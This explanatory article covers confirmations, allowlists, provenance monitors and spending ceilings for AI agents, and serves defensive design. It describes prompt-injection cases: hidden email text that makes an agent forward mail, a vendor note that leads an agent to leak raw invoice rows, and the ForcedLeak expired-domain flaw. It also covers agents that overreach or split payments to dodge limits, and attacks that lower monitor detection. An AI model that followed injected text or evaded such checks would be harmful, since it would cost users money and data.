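# Out-of-band user confirmation for high-impact and variable-cost actions by AI agents

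## How an AI agent acts through tools, and what a confirmation is

Out-of-band user confirmation is a safeguard for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for a person. Before the agent sends a message, shares a file or spends money, separate software shows the user the proposed action and waits for a yes or a no. The agent cannot write to or answer on the channel that carries the request and the reply. Developers want this safeguard because agents now have access to mailboxes, payment accounts and customer records, and sometimes misuse that access by mistake or because someone has misled them. People stop reading requests that come too often, so developers have to choose which actions need confirmation and ensure that users can trust the requests.

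The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI developers), provisionally defines it as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. The tools distinguish an agent from a chatbot, and the harm can occur when the agent uses them.

### One payment, from request to effect

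A hypothetical small firm uses an AI agent as its bookkeeping assistant. The agent reads the firm's mailbox and ledger, and it can act on the outside world by sending files, paying invoices and texting customers. The owner types, "Pay the March invoice from our supplier."

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, the developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the arguments it takes. The assistant first uses a search tool to find the invoice in the mailbox, and the contents of the invoice come back to the model as more text to read. Then the model writes something like this:

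```
pay_invoice(payee="supplier", invoice="2231", amount_usd=1840.00)
```

That line is a tool call, a structured request to run a function outside the model, with named arguments. No money has moved yet, because the call first goes to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that manages its prompts, memory and access to tools. The harness checks that the function exists, that the arguments have the right form and that the firm's rules permit the payment. If all three checks pass, it runs the payment tool with the firm's own banking credentials, and the bank transfers $1,840. The tool returns a payment reference, the model reads it, and the owner gets a message reporting the payment.

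Because the call has a fixed form, conventional code can check it, for example by comparing the amount with a limit and the payee with a register. An essay from O'Reilly, the technical publisher, considers an agent that instead writes a sentence such as "please approve the Acme invoice". The only software that could interpret that sentence is another language model, which would have the same weaknesses as the first.

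### How a call goes wrong without a stolen password

A tool call can do damage even when nobody has broken into anything. In a harmful bank transfer, for example, the credentials are genuine and the bank receives an ordinary instruction from its customer. The fault occurred earlier, in whatever led the model to write the call.

An assistant's unwanted actions are often plain mistakes. It might pay Monday's version of an invoice after the supplier sent a corrected one on Tuesday, or attach the whole payroll folder when the owner asked it to send the auditor "the March figures". Google DeepMind (2026) analysed a million tasks by coding agents and found that most of the events flagged as suspect did not come from adversarial intent. Often the agent had misread the request or was overeager to reach the user's goal. The proportion may be different in bookkeeping, but the same kinds of error surely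 occur there.

Better models will reduce such mistakes but not eliminate them, because the request itself is partly at fault. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, point out that an instruction like "fix this bug" leaves gaps, some of which concern things only the user knows. Even a more capable model cannot recover information that nobody gave it. "The March figures" leaves such a gap if the owner has never told the assistant which files the auditor may see.

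The other cause is prompt injection, in which the agent reads material containing text that it wrongly follows as an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender, with hidden text that directs the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. The user doesn't have to do anything except have an agent that reads their mail. The bookkeeping assistant could encounter such text in an invoice, a customer's reply or a spreadsheet comment.

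Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the owner's request and the body of a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it computes with. Hardware separates an operating system's core from the programs it runs, and O'Reilly's essay observes that a language model has no such boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, made the same point at a 2026 conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. Developers train models to give a system's own instructions more weight than text from a web page. This helps a good deal, but it creates only a strong tendency, which an attacker can keep testing until it fails.

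An agent is riskier when it has access to private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The developer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for this combination. The bookkeeping assistant has all three, and it would be of little use to the firm if it lacked any of them.

### Where the defences stand in late 2026

The strongest models now resist most injection attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. The attackers could see the whole conversation, which a stranger sending an email cannot. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan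 in which an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for the model before it.

Companies also put filters around the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded 3.7% of the time with the model alone. With two filters added, one scanning incoming text and the other blocking dangerous actions, no attacks succeeded across 129 test scenarios. These are Anthropic's measurements of its own product.

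Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November, that prompt injection is not close to being solved, although human attackers now rarely succeed against the best models. Fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from one public arena succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. An automated attacker still succeeded, and every model they tested became easier to hijack as the attacker's own model grew more capable. The researchers switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini and tried to induce harmless tool calls, so that a model could not resist an attack by recognising danger. The experiment therefore tested how well a model keeps instructions and data apart, and does not estimate how often a finished product would lose someone's money.

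Compromise rates also vary widely between models, which averages don't show. Gray Swan's public tracker, as reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, puts the chance of compromise across 15 attacks at 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that includes many small and older models without added defences, found that 19.6% of attack runs ended in compromise on average, with 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A small firm that buys an inexpensive assistant may not know which model it runs on.

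None of these percentages is the chance that a given email will cause a loss, since most emails carry no attack. But they mean designers can't assume every attack will fail, particularly when an attacker who fails can send another email. This explains the interest in checks on the proposed action itself, whatever led the model to propose it.

### Allow, ask and deny

Teaching slides from UT Austin reduce the design of agent permissions to deciding what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Software usually implements these decisions as rules. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, an allow rule lets the agent use a tool without manual approval, an ask rule makes the software prompt the user each time, and a deny rule blocks the tool.

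The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. Suppose the bookkeeping firm has an allow rule for payments to its supplier and an ask rule for any payment above $10,000. A $12,000 payment to the supplier fits both, so the software asks the user to confirm. Developers can also attach a hook, a small program that inspects each call before the software checks the rules. A hook can refuse a call, but Anthropic specifies that a hook's "allow" does not skip the deny and ask rules.

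O'Reilly's essay illustrates such a rule with a sample policy for a purchasing agent. The policy restricts payments to registered vendors, requires a person's approval above $10,000 and caps payments at $50,000. When the agent proposes to pay an invoice for $1.2 million, the software discards the call, notifies a person and never contacts the payment system. It can do this without determining the cause of the error, which could be an injected instruction or a misplaced decimal point.

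An allowlist applies this idea to recipients. It is a list, fixed in advance, of the people and companies the agent may send to or pay without asking. The user decides on each name once, at leisure, instead of every time it comes up.

### What counts as a confirmation

A confirmation is a request to the user to allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. The user's "yes" is an approval. Clarifying questions and receipts are not confirmations. If the assistant asks whether the owner means Monday's invoice or Tuesday's correction, her answer helps it decide what to propose, but it has not yet proposed a payment for her to allow or refuse. A receipt arrives after the transfer, when she can no longer prevent it.

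An agent can continue working after a user refuses an action. According to Anthropic, when a Claude Code user answers no and adds a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and takes it into account as it continues. Answering no without a comment to a prompt from the main conversation stops the turn. By adding a comment, the owner who sees the wrong invoice number can refuse the payment and point to the right invoice in one step.

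The Frontier Model Forum recommends confirmations for high-stakes or irreversible actions because they give the user a chance to catch errors caused by poor reasoning, misunderstood instructions or injections. Developers seem to agree. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is running, 16 let users limit what the agent can access, and 14 let users write policies. None of the 21 relied on a language model alone to judge safety. Wang and colleagues take this convergence as evidence that human participation is more reliable than the automated alternatives. It may be, but adoption figures show only what companies chose to ship, not how many bad actions users refused, and the same paper describes current approval prompts as badly flawed.

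### A yes in the chat and a yes outside it

Suppose the assistant writes in its chat window, "I'm about to pay the supplier's March invoice. Is that all right?", and the owner types "yes". This works as a confirmation when the assistant is cooperative and accurate, but it fails when a safeguard is needed. The assistant wrote the question, so if it has misread the invoice or is following an instruction from a stranger's email, the owner sees a description that repeats the error or leaves out the part that matters. Her "yes" is then added to the text the model reads. If nothing outside the model is holding the payment back, preventing a wrong payment depends on the model correctly judging whether she agreed and to what.

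In an out-of-band confirmation, the question and the answer pass through a channel the agent doesn't control. When the agent tries to make a payment, the harness halts the tool call and displays the payee, amount and invoice number from that call on a separate trusted screen, such as an approval app on the owner's phone. The harness holds the payment until she presses a button there. Her answer goes directly to the harness, which then runs the payment or discards it. The agent can write anything in the chat, but it can't change what the phone displays or press the button.

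### The firm's 402 recipients

The owner has set up an allowlist for the bookkeeping assistant with the firm's auditor, one supplier and 400 customers on it. When the assistant proposes to send a file, a payment or a text to anyone else, the harness asks her first. If the recipient is on the list, the harness runs the call at once.

The list of approved recipients stops the crudest thefts, such as a payment to an account nobody at the firm has heard of. It also spares the owner a question each time the assistant sends the auditor a ledger or a customer a reminder, which is most of its work. But the list restricts only who receives something, so it allows a mistaken text to all 400 customers as readily as a text to one customer about an overdue bill. The owner would have wanted to be asked about the mistaken text, but if the assistant asked about every text, she might as well send them herself.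 When should the assistant still ask, if she has already approved every recipient?

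## What a recipient allowlist checks and what it misses

To apply the owner's allowlist, the harness takes the recipient from the tool call and looks for it on the list. The call passes if the recipient is there, and nothing else in it affects the result. With the supplier and the auditor on the list, all three of these calls pass:

```
pay_invoice(payee="supplier", invoice="2231", amount_usd=1840.00)
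pay_invoice(payee="supplier", invoice="2231", amount_usd=18400.00)
send_file(to="auditor", file="payroll_all_staff.xlsx")
```

The supplier's invoice is for $1,840, and the owner never meant the auditor to have the payroll of every employee.

### What the list stops

The harness checks recipients against the allowlist mechanically, so a stranger's email can't make it skip the check, even if the email has completely misled the model. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) argues that in web applications, blocking a forbidden destination can stop an attack that depends on reaching it, even after the attacker has taken control of the model.

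*Environment Steering* (2026), which describes a way to control where an agent's data may flow, makes the stronger claim that private data cannot reach an attacker, whatever the message contains, if the user's own request names the destination and the software permits no other. An allowlist is then enough to prevent theft. It has to cover every tool that can send data or money to an outside party, including tools the task doesn't need, because an injected instruction could make the agent call any of them. The claim also assumes that no attacker controls the named destination.

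Some requests don't name a destination. "Pay the electrician's bill" contains no account number, so the assistant has to read it from the bill. *Environment Steering* requires the number to come from the document the user pointed to and scans that document for injected instructions. The bookkeeping firm's harness takes a simpler approach and prompts the owner, because the electrician isn't on her list. She answers one question for each new payee and none for the 402 recipients she has already approved.

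### How European banks use such a list

Banks in the European Union already work with a similar list. When a customer makes an electronic payment, the bank normally has to apply strong customer authentication, which requires at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the customer knows, such as a password, something they possess, such as a phone, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Article 13 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets the bank skip this check when the payee is on the customer's list of trusted beneficiaries. The customer must pass strong authentication to create or change the list.

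An agent's allowlist needs the same protection against changes. If the assistant could add names, an injected instruction could make it approve a stranger and then pay them. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that adding a payee requires strong authentication, even when the customer does it immediately before paying. The EBA has also said that when a customer starts a payment through an outside service, the bank, not that service, decides whether the exemption applies. For the bookkeeping firm, these rules would mean that only the owner can edit the list and only the harness can apply it.

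Article 13 sets no limit on the size of a payment to a trusted beneficiary. By contrast, the exemption for small online payments covers only payments of up to €30, and it also limits the total or the number of payments since the last authentication. The exemption for recurring payments requires the same amount each time.

Banks still have to monitor these payments. Article 2 requires them to consider at least the amount, known fraud scenarios, stolen credentials, signs of malware and abnormal use of any device or software they have given the customer. However, the EBA has clarified that this general monitoring need not happen in real time and usually follows the payment, so a bank may notice a strange transfer only after the money has left. A bank that becomes suspicious earlier can still ask the customer to authenticate, since the European Commission states in the regulation's preamble that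 banks using an exemption should be free to apply strong authentication at any time.

Fraud on these transfers is rare, but more common than on credit transfers overall. The European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority reported in December 2025 that fraud made up about 0.004% of the value of exempt transfers to trusted beneficiaries in 2024, or €4 in every €100,000, compared with 0.001% for all credit transfers. The difference doesn't prove that the exemption causes fraud, because banks apply it to a particular selection of payments. One possible explanation is that fraudsters persuade customers to add them to the list, and authentication doesn't stop a deceived customer from approving the wrong name. According to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025), which summarises the same report, manipulation of the payer was the dominant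 type of credit-transfer fraud in nearly every reporting country, and users bore around 85% of the losses from credit-transfer fraud.

EU lawmakers seem to want both trusted-beneficiary lists and closer monitoring. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December 2026 as the provisional date for the European Parliament's vote on replacement rules, most of which would not apply until late 2028 or 2029. Zammit and Savona, of the law firm WH Partners, write that the compromise text makes it clearer how exemptions such as trusted-beneficiary lists apply. Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* says that payment providers will have to monitor transactions based on risk and behaviour.

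This is good evidence that a list of known payees is a workable safeguard, but it applies only partly to AI agents. Article 13 applies when the payer initiates the payment. Someone at the firm has usually entered the amount and submitted the payment, so the exemption removes only a repeated identity check. When an AI agent pays a listed supplier, a language model produces the amount and perhaps nobody has looked at it, so the same exemption removes the only human check.

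### What can differ between two calls to the same recipient

The simplest error that a recipient allowlist misses is a wrong amount, such as the extra zero in $18,400. It also misses a duplicate payment, because the harness checks each call separately and keeps no count. The mistaken text reaches 400 customers for the same reason, since each message goes to an approved phone number. Developers can add limits on amounts and counts, as in the purchasing policy described earlier, but these are separate rules and need tuning. A firm that texts every customer about its holiday closure needs a limit of at least 400, which also lets the mistaken text through.

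A recipient allowlist also doesn't check timing. The assistant might pay an invoice that the supplier has since corrected, or send a customer an embarrassing reminder about an overdue bill an hour after the customer paid it.

The allowlist also doesn't record why the owner approved each recipient. She approved the auditor for the annual audit. If the assistant sends the auditor a customer's complaint because both emails mention "the March account", the harness confirms that the auditor is on the list and runs the call.

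Some destinations also have more readers than their names suggest. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests whether computer-using agents share information appropriately, includes instructions telling an agent to work out who will read its output. Every invitee can see a calendar event's description, including people outside the organisation, and a merchant logs shop orders. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a proposed method for making agents reason about privacy before they act, also identifies calendar descriptions and group threads as ways for information to reach too many people. If the owner puts a shared calendar on her list, she in effect approves everyone who is later invited.

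An approved service can also pass data on. Suppose the firm uploads documents to an accounting platform that automatically copies them to an outside payroll contractor. The harness checks the transfer to the platform but cannot detect the copying that follows.

### An approved address that anyone could buy

A 2025 case concerns the upkeep of such a list. Salesforce's Agentforce platform runs AI agents that work with customer records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that researchers at Noma Security found a flaw in the platform, known as ForcedLeak, that could have let attackers steal customer data through prompt injection. The flaw received a severity score of 9.4.

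Salesforce's software had a list of trusted web domains, but one domain's registration had expired. The Hacker News' *Salesforce patches critical ForcedLeak* (2025) reports that anyone could have bought it for as little as $5. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, quotes Noma's explanation that an expired domain keeps its trusted status after a malicious buyer takes it over. The list would have worked as designed and still let data reach the buyer, because the domain was approved.

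Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* dates the fixes to 8 September 2025 and the public disclosure to 25 September. Salesforce regained control of the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Researchers demonstrated this weakness, so it is evidence of how an allowlist can fail, not of how often thieves exploit such failures. Salesforce's remedy included stricter enforcement of an allowlist, a sound idea that depended on someone keeping the entries current.

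The bookkeeping firm's list will become outdated in the same way. Phone companies reassign numbers, so some of the 400 numbers that belonged to customers in January may belong to strangers by December. A thief may take over the supplier's mailbox. Bank accounts have some protection. Since October 2025, euro-area providers have had to offer a check of the payee's name on euro transfers, according to The Paypers. That check can reveal that an account is in somebody else's name, but not that a thief has gained control of the supplier's real account.

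### The auditor's file

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the problem lies in the agent's own earlier steps, unlike the previous cases, where it was visible in the call or in the outside world. An agent is reconciling a firm's supplier invoices, and the user tells it that the outside auditor may receive "summary totals only". Injected instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then proposes to send report.csv to the auditor.

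The user permits the tool and the auditor is an approved recipient, so an allowlist passes the call. A person who saw only the recipient and the unremarkable file name would probably approve it too.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004) explains what is wrong with the transfer. It holds that information always moves within a context, such as a medical visit or an audit, and that each context has norms about what may move and how. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) lists the five elements the theory uses to describe a flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, such as consent, confidentiality or a legal requirement. Changing any one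 element produces a different flow, and someone has to judge again whether it is justified.

| Element | What the user allowed | What the agent proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The firm | The firm |
| Recipient | The auditor | The auditor |
| Subject | The suppliers as a group | Each supplier individually |
| Type of information | Summary totals | Raw invoice rows |
| Transmission principle | For the audit, totals only | Outside the user's restriction |

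*Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a system that applies the theory of contextual integrity to document retrieval. According to the paper, a flow respects contextual integrity only when all five elements fit the norms. The allowlist checks only the recipient. The auditor should receive the totals but not the rows, and a single allowlist entry for the auditor can't express that distinction.

A finer list could let the auditor receive the March total but not the individual invoices. *PrivacyFlow*, for example, gives each sensitive fact its own set of permitted recipients. Someone then has to decide which facts are sensitive and who may have them, which is far more work than approving 402 names. Such a list also misses what a recipient could deduce from the facts they are allowed to have. If only one supplier sent an invoice in March, the total reveals the amount of that invoice. *PrivacyFlow*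 tries to close this gap separately, by simulating these deductions.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the contexts and norms Nissenbaum's theory relies on may be hard to identify in advance, because an agent can turn one instruction into actions across several services at once. Researchers disagree about whether to revise, supplement or replace the theory. The auditor's case avoids most of this difficulty because the user stated the norm in three words, but there is still the practical problem of noticing that the agent is about to break it.

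### Local and cumulative violations

Hossain and colleagues call a violation local if it is evident from the proposed call and its arguments, as with a transfer to a prohibited recipient. A violation is cumulative if recognising it requires relating the call to earlier events or to the material the agent used to make a file, as with sending report.csv.

An allowlist can catch only local violations that involve the recipient. Tests for amounts, file types or times of day would catch more local violations, but no test of the call alone would reveal where the contents of report.csv came from.

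Their monitor therefore keeps a history. It records each tool call the agent actually issues, with its arguments and effects, and ignores the agent's own description of what it did. From these records it builds a graph of which files the agent derived from which others, where it copied them and to whom it gave access. Whenever the agent writes a new file, the file inherits the ancestry of everything the agent used to write it:

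```
ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ ... ∪ ancestry(input k)
```

The symbol ∪ combines the sets, and ⊇ means that the new file's ancestry contains at least everything in them. A file inherits from each input even if the agent copied nothing from it, so that a sensitive origin cannot silently drop out of the record.

However, knowing that a file was derived from the raw invoice rows doesn't settle the auditor's case, because a legitimate file of totals is derived from them too. The user's policy therefore has to specify which transformations are acceptable as well as who may receive what. The monitor then checks whether the agent produced the outgoing file by adding up the rows, which satisfies "summary totals only", or by copying them, which violates it.

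Before a consequential action, the monitor works out what the action would do and returns one of three verdicts. It first checks whether its record of the relevant history is complete and returns "unknown" if it isn't, so missing evidence never counts as a sign of safety. If the record is complete, it returns "violation" when the effect would break the user's policy and "allowed" otherwise. In the version Hossain and colleagues tested, a gate in front of the tools blocked both violations and unknowns. They suggest that a product could instead refer unknowns to the user and state what evidence is missing.

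### How well the monitor worked

The tests covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement. Hossain and colleagues wrote pairs of scenarios, each with an attack and a harmless version, and held back 24 pairs from development. Sixteen of the held-back attacks were cumulative and eight were local. Five scripted variants of each pair gave 120 points at which the agent was about to commit a violation and 120 matching harmless ones.

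The monitor detected 107 of the 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven, and returned "unknown" for six. It caught 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones, so cumulative violations, the harder category, were also harder for software to detect. On the harmless cases, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice.

They then tested the gate on two agents built on small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Each agent went through 120 harmless and 120 malicious runs with the gate on and off.

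| Agent | Gate | Harmless runs completed | Malicious runs with an unsafe effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Off | 104 of 120 | 52 of 120 (43.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | On | 100 of 120 | 6 of 120 (5.0%) |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 110 of 120 | 58 of 120 (48.3%) |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 106 of 120 | 7 of 120 (5.8%) |

The agents proposed as many unsafe actions with the gate on as with it off, 58 for Llama and 64 for Qwen, but the gate prevented most of them from running. With the gate off, the test software approved every proposal, so these figures compare the gate with a user who always says yes. An attentive user would presumably have stopped some of the actions. The same paper tests this in a separate study of how people judge such requests.

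When the researchers removed the links between files from the monitor, its detection of cumulative violations in the Llama tests fell from 86.2% to 60.0%. Without the accumulated record of earlier events, it fell to 20.0%. This result is probably the most relevant to allowlists, because a monitor with no history has to judge each call more or less alone. It caught only one in five cumulative violations, even though it had more information than a recipient's name. When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's policy, leaving only general warnings that an action looked sensitive, detection fell to 37.5% and false alerts rose from five to 15 in 120.

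Attacks adapted to evade the monitor also lowered its detection of cumulative violations to 75.0%. These attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who could keep adjusting might do better. When part of the event record was missing, detection fell to 63.8%. Because the gate blocked unknowns, only eight of 120 malicious runs produced an unsafe effect in that condition, but the agent completed only 76.7% of its harmless tasks. The check adds a median of 24 milliseconds and no further calls to a language model.

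These results are encouraging for a first test, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. The 120 violations are variants of 24 scripted attacks, so they aren't 120 independent trials. Both agents run on small models well behind the strongest of late 2026, which resist most injections, so the 43.3% is a poor estimate of how often a current product would fail. The largest doubt is whether the monitor would have the complete and trustworthy record of every step that it assumes. In a real office, someone might download a spreadsheet, edit it at home and upload it under another name. The record would then no longer link the new file to the original, and the monitor could at best return "unknown".

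The monitor also needs a restriction to enforce. In the auditor's case, the user typed "summary totals only". If an owner types just "send the auditor the March figures", the monitor has nothing to compare the file with, however well it traces the file's origins. Payments have a similar problem because a rule against spending more than $2,000 can't stop a call whose price nobody knows yet.

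## Actions whose cost is not known in advance

The final price of a variable-cost action depends on quantity, destination, usage or later events, so it isn't known when the agent proposes the action. Sending a text message is one example. Unlike a tool call to pay an invoice for a stated amount, the call to send a text contains only a phone number and the message, and the messaging provider works out the charge.

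Suppose the owner wants to tell all 400 customers that the office will close for a holiday. Phone networks split a long text into parts, and the firm's provider charges for each part. With hypothetical prices, two versions of the job compare like this:

```
400 customers × 1 part  × $0.01 per part = $4
400 customers × 5 parts × $0.10 per part = $200
```

In the second version, the assistant adds several paragraphs about payment terms and uses the firm's backup provider, which charges ten times as much. The cost is 50 times higher, but neither the owner's allowlist nor a limit on the number of messages can detect the difference, because both versions go to the same 400 approved customers. The firm can afford a $200 bill, but charges for computing and freight multiply in the same way and can be much larger.

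### Where the variation comes from

| Source of variation | Example at the firm | When the harness can know the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Metered units | Parts of a text, pages at a printing service | Before the action, once the content is final |
| Destination | A text or parcel to a customer abroad | Before the action, from a price list |
| Fees and tips | A delivery charge or a courier's tip | Usually at checkout |
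| Retries and loops | A second attempt after a lost reply | As the attempts happen |
| Usage-billed computing | Reading a year's invoices with a language model | Roughly beforehand, exactly afterwards |
| Bids and exchange rates | An auction for office furniture, an invoice in euros | When the auction ends or the bank converts the money |

When the cost depends on metered units or the destination, it is often unknown only because nobody has calculated it. A harness that counts the units and looks up the rate can give the owner an exact price before she decides. The other sources of variable cost involve uncertainty that calculation cannot remove beforehand.

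Retries can add costs that are easy to overlook. If the messaging provider sends a text but its reply never reaches the harness, and the harness tries again, the firm pays twice and the customer gets two texts. Loops are worse, because agents that call one another can keep running up charges indefinitely.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a gateway between agents and their tools that deals with both computing costs and loops. It limits the depth of request chains and tracks tokens and paid calls to outside services for each task, agent and user. When a task exceeds its budget, the gateway ends the chain of calls and returns an error. This is adequate when each step costs a fraction of a cent, because the overshoot is tiny, but if a single step can cost hundreds of dollars, the firm already owes the money by the time the gateway stops the task.

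### From an estimate to a spending ceiling

The remedy is a spending ceiling, the maximum cost a user approves for an action or a period when the exact cost is unknown. For the holiday texts it would work as follows:

1. The harness estimates the cost from the number of recipients, the length of the text and the provider's rates.
2. It shows the owner the estimate, $4, together with a ceiling of $10, and she approves both.
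3. It reserves $10 of the firm's messaging budget for this job.
4. It sends the texts one by one and keeps a running total.
5. It stops before any text that could take the total above $10, and asks her again.
6. When the job ends, it reports the actual cost and releases whatever remains of the $10.

The fifth step depends on a comparison that the harness makes before every text:

```
spent so far + highest possible cost of the next text ≤ ceiling
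```

Suppose the estimate was wrong, and the provider's report on the first text shows a charge of $0.50 instead of $0.01. The harness uses the higher figure from then on. After 20 texts it has spent $10, and another would exceed the ceiling, so it stops with 380 customers still to text. The owner can then approve a higher ceiling or ask for a shorter message. The ceiling covers only a change in price, so if the assistant rewrites the text after she has approved it, the harness has to ask her again.

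Reserving the money keeps tasks that run at the same time from overspending a shared budget. If the messaging budget has $50 left and two jobs each need $30, both would pass a check at the same moment and together spend $60. With reservations, the first job leaves only $20 available, so the second has to wait for the owner's approval.

The cost ceiling works only if the harness can put an upper bound on the cost of each step. Sometimes the harness can set that bound itself, for instance by entering a maximum bid in an auction or limiting how long a computing job may run. Where it can't, the user should probably see a warning that the cost has no known limit instead of a reassuring estimate.

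Stopping a job halfway can also do harm. A holiday notice that reaches only 20 of 400 customers is a minor problem, but a payroll that stops after the twentieth employee is a serious one. The harness should compare the worst case with the ceiling before starting a job like payroll.

Choosing the ceiling takes some judgement, because a ceiling of $4.01 would mean interrupting the owner if the provider charged for two retries, while one of $500 would allow the $200 version. The worst-case cost of sending texts is easy to calculate, so the margin can be small. The cost of an open-ended research task is much harder to predict, so the owner may do better to approve a modest amount and decide again when the agent has spent it.

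### Large costs in small pieces

A limit on each action fails when a large cost is split across several actions. If the harness asks for confirmation only when a text costs more than $1, all 400 texts at $0.50 each go through, for a total of $200. Five payments of $1,900 each pass a $2,000 limit but total $9,500. A careless assistant could send the texts without any attacker involved, and a hijacked agent could split a payment on purpose.

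Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, call this threshold splitting. Their approval gateway keeps a running total of everything a user's agents do, except reading, over a time window. The default limits are five actions or $200 per 600 seconds. If the next action would cross either limit, the gateway asks the user for approval again, even if she has given a standing grant, which is an approval that also covers later similar actions within stated limits.

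In the bookkeeping example, the dollar limit would hardly help, since the expensive version of the job costs exactly $200. The limit of five actions would stop that version at the sixth text, when the firm has spent $2.50, but it would stop the $4 version at the same point. For bulk messages, it therefore makes more sense to show the owner the whole batch once, with the total cost and a ceiling.

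The length of the window matters too. A day has 144 periods of 600 seconds, so an agent that stayed just below $200 in each could spend nearly $28,800 in a day without crossing the limit. A firm of this size would want daily and monthly limits as well.

A firm with several agents also needs an overall limit that they share. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes one for actions that nobody can undo. In its running example, checking each action separately lets the agents exceed the overall limit by a factor of 2.4, while the shared budget keeps them within it. The example is an illustration and doesn't measure how real fleets of agents behave. But the reasoning is sound, because a single price alert or injected instruction can prompt many agents to do the same thing at once, so their risks don't average out. The paper also warns against counting every action as one unit, since a limit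 low enough for bank transfers would block harmless text messages, and one high enough for text messages would allow too many transfers.

In some cases, however, a limit on the number of changes protects better than a limit on the amount. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves the original recipients, one alternative recipient for each payment, and at most one switch to an alternative. The payer then leaves, and the business decides to switch the 12-unit payment. All four payments fall due before the payment software can verify that decision.

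If the software limits the total value of switched payments, the limit must be at least 12 units for the agent to make the switch the business wants. A hijacked agent could use those 12 units to switch all three small payments and send the large one to its old recipient, so all 24 units would go to the wrong recipients. If the software instead permits one switch of any size, a hijacked agent can misdirect only the large payment and one small one, 16 units in total.

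Zheng and colleagues generalise this to any number of permitted switches, *q*, provided that a switch changes the recipient and leaves the amount alone:

```
worst loss with an amount limit = H + K
worst loss with a count limit   = H + S
```

H is the total of the *q* largest payments. K is the largest total that some of the remaining payments can reach without exceeding H, and S is the total of the *q* largest remaining payments. In the example, H is 12, K is 12 and S is 4. S never exceeds K, so in this setting the count limit is at least as good. When all the payments are equal, the two limits give the same result.

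The advantage is modest with more realistic amounts. The count limit reduced the worst loss by 10% to 17% on payments adapted from two datasets, and by only 2.69% on another set of 760 cases. Neither limit can prevent the loss of the 16 units, because the hijacked agent's actions look exactly like another plan the payer approved. The risk disappears if the payments can wait until the software has verified the current plan. Zheng and colleagues assume that an attacker already controls the agent, so the figures don't indicate how often such losses occur. Together with the objection to pure counting, the results are a good argument for limiting both the number of actions and their total cost, as Kodathala and colleagues do.

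### How card payments handle an unknown amount

Banks faced this problem long before AI agents existed. When a driver starts refuelling or a guest checks into a hotel, the final bill is not yet known. The EU's current payment law, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), covers card payments that the payee initiates before the exact amount is known. Under the provision on the EBA's *Article 75* page, the bank may block money on the payer's account only if the payer has consented to the exact amount of the block. Once the bank learns the actual price, it must release the blocked funds without undue delay.

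Article 5(3) of the European Commission's regulation on strong customer authentication then ties the customer's authentication code to that blocked amount. The code normally becomes invalid if the amount or the payee changes, so this rule lets banks authenticate a payment before the final amount is known. The customer approves a maximum, much as the bookkeeping firm's owner does.

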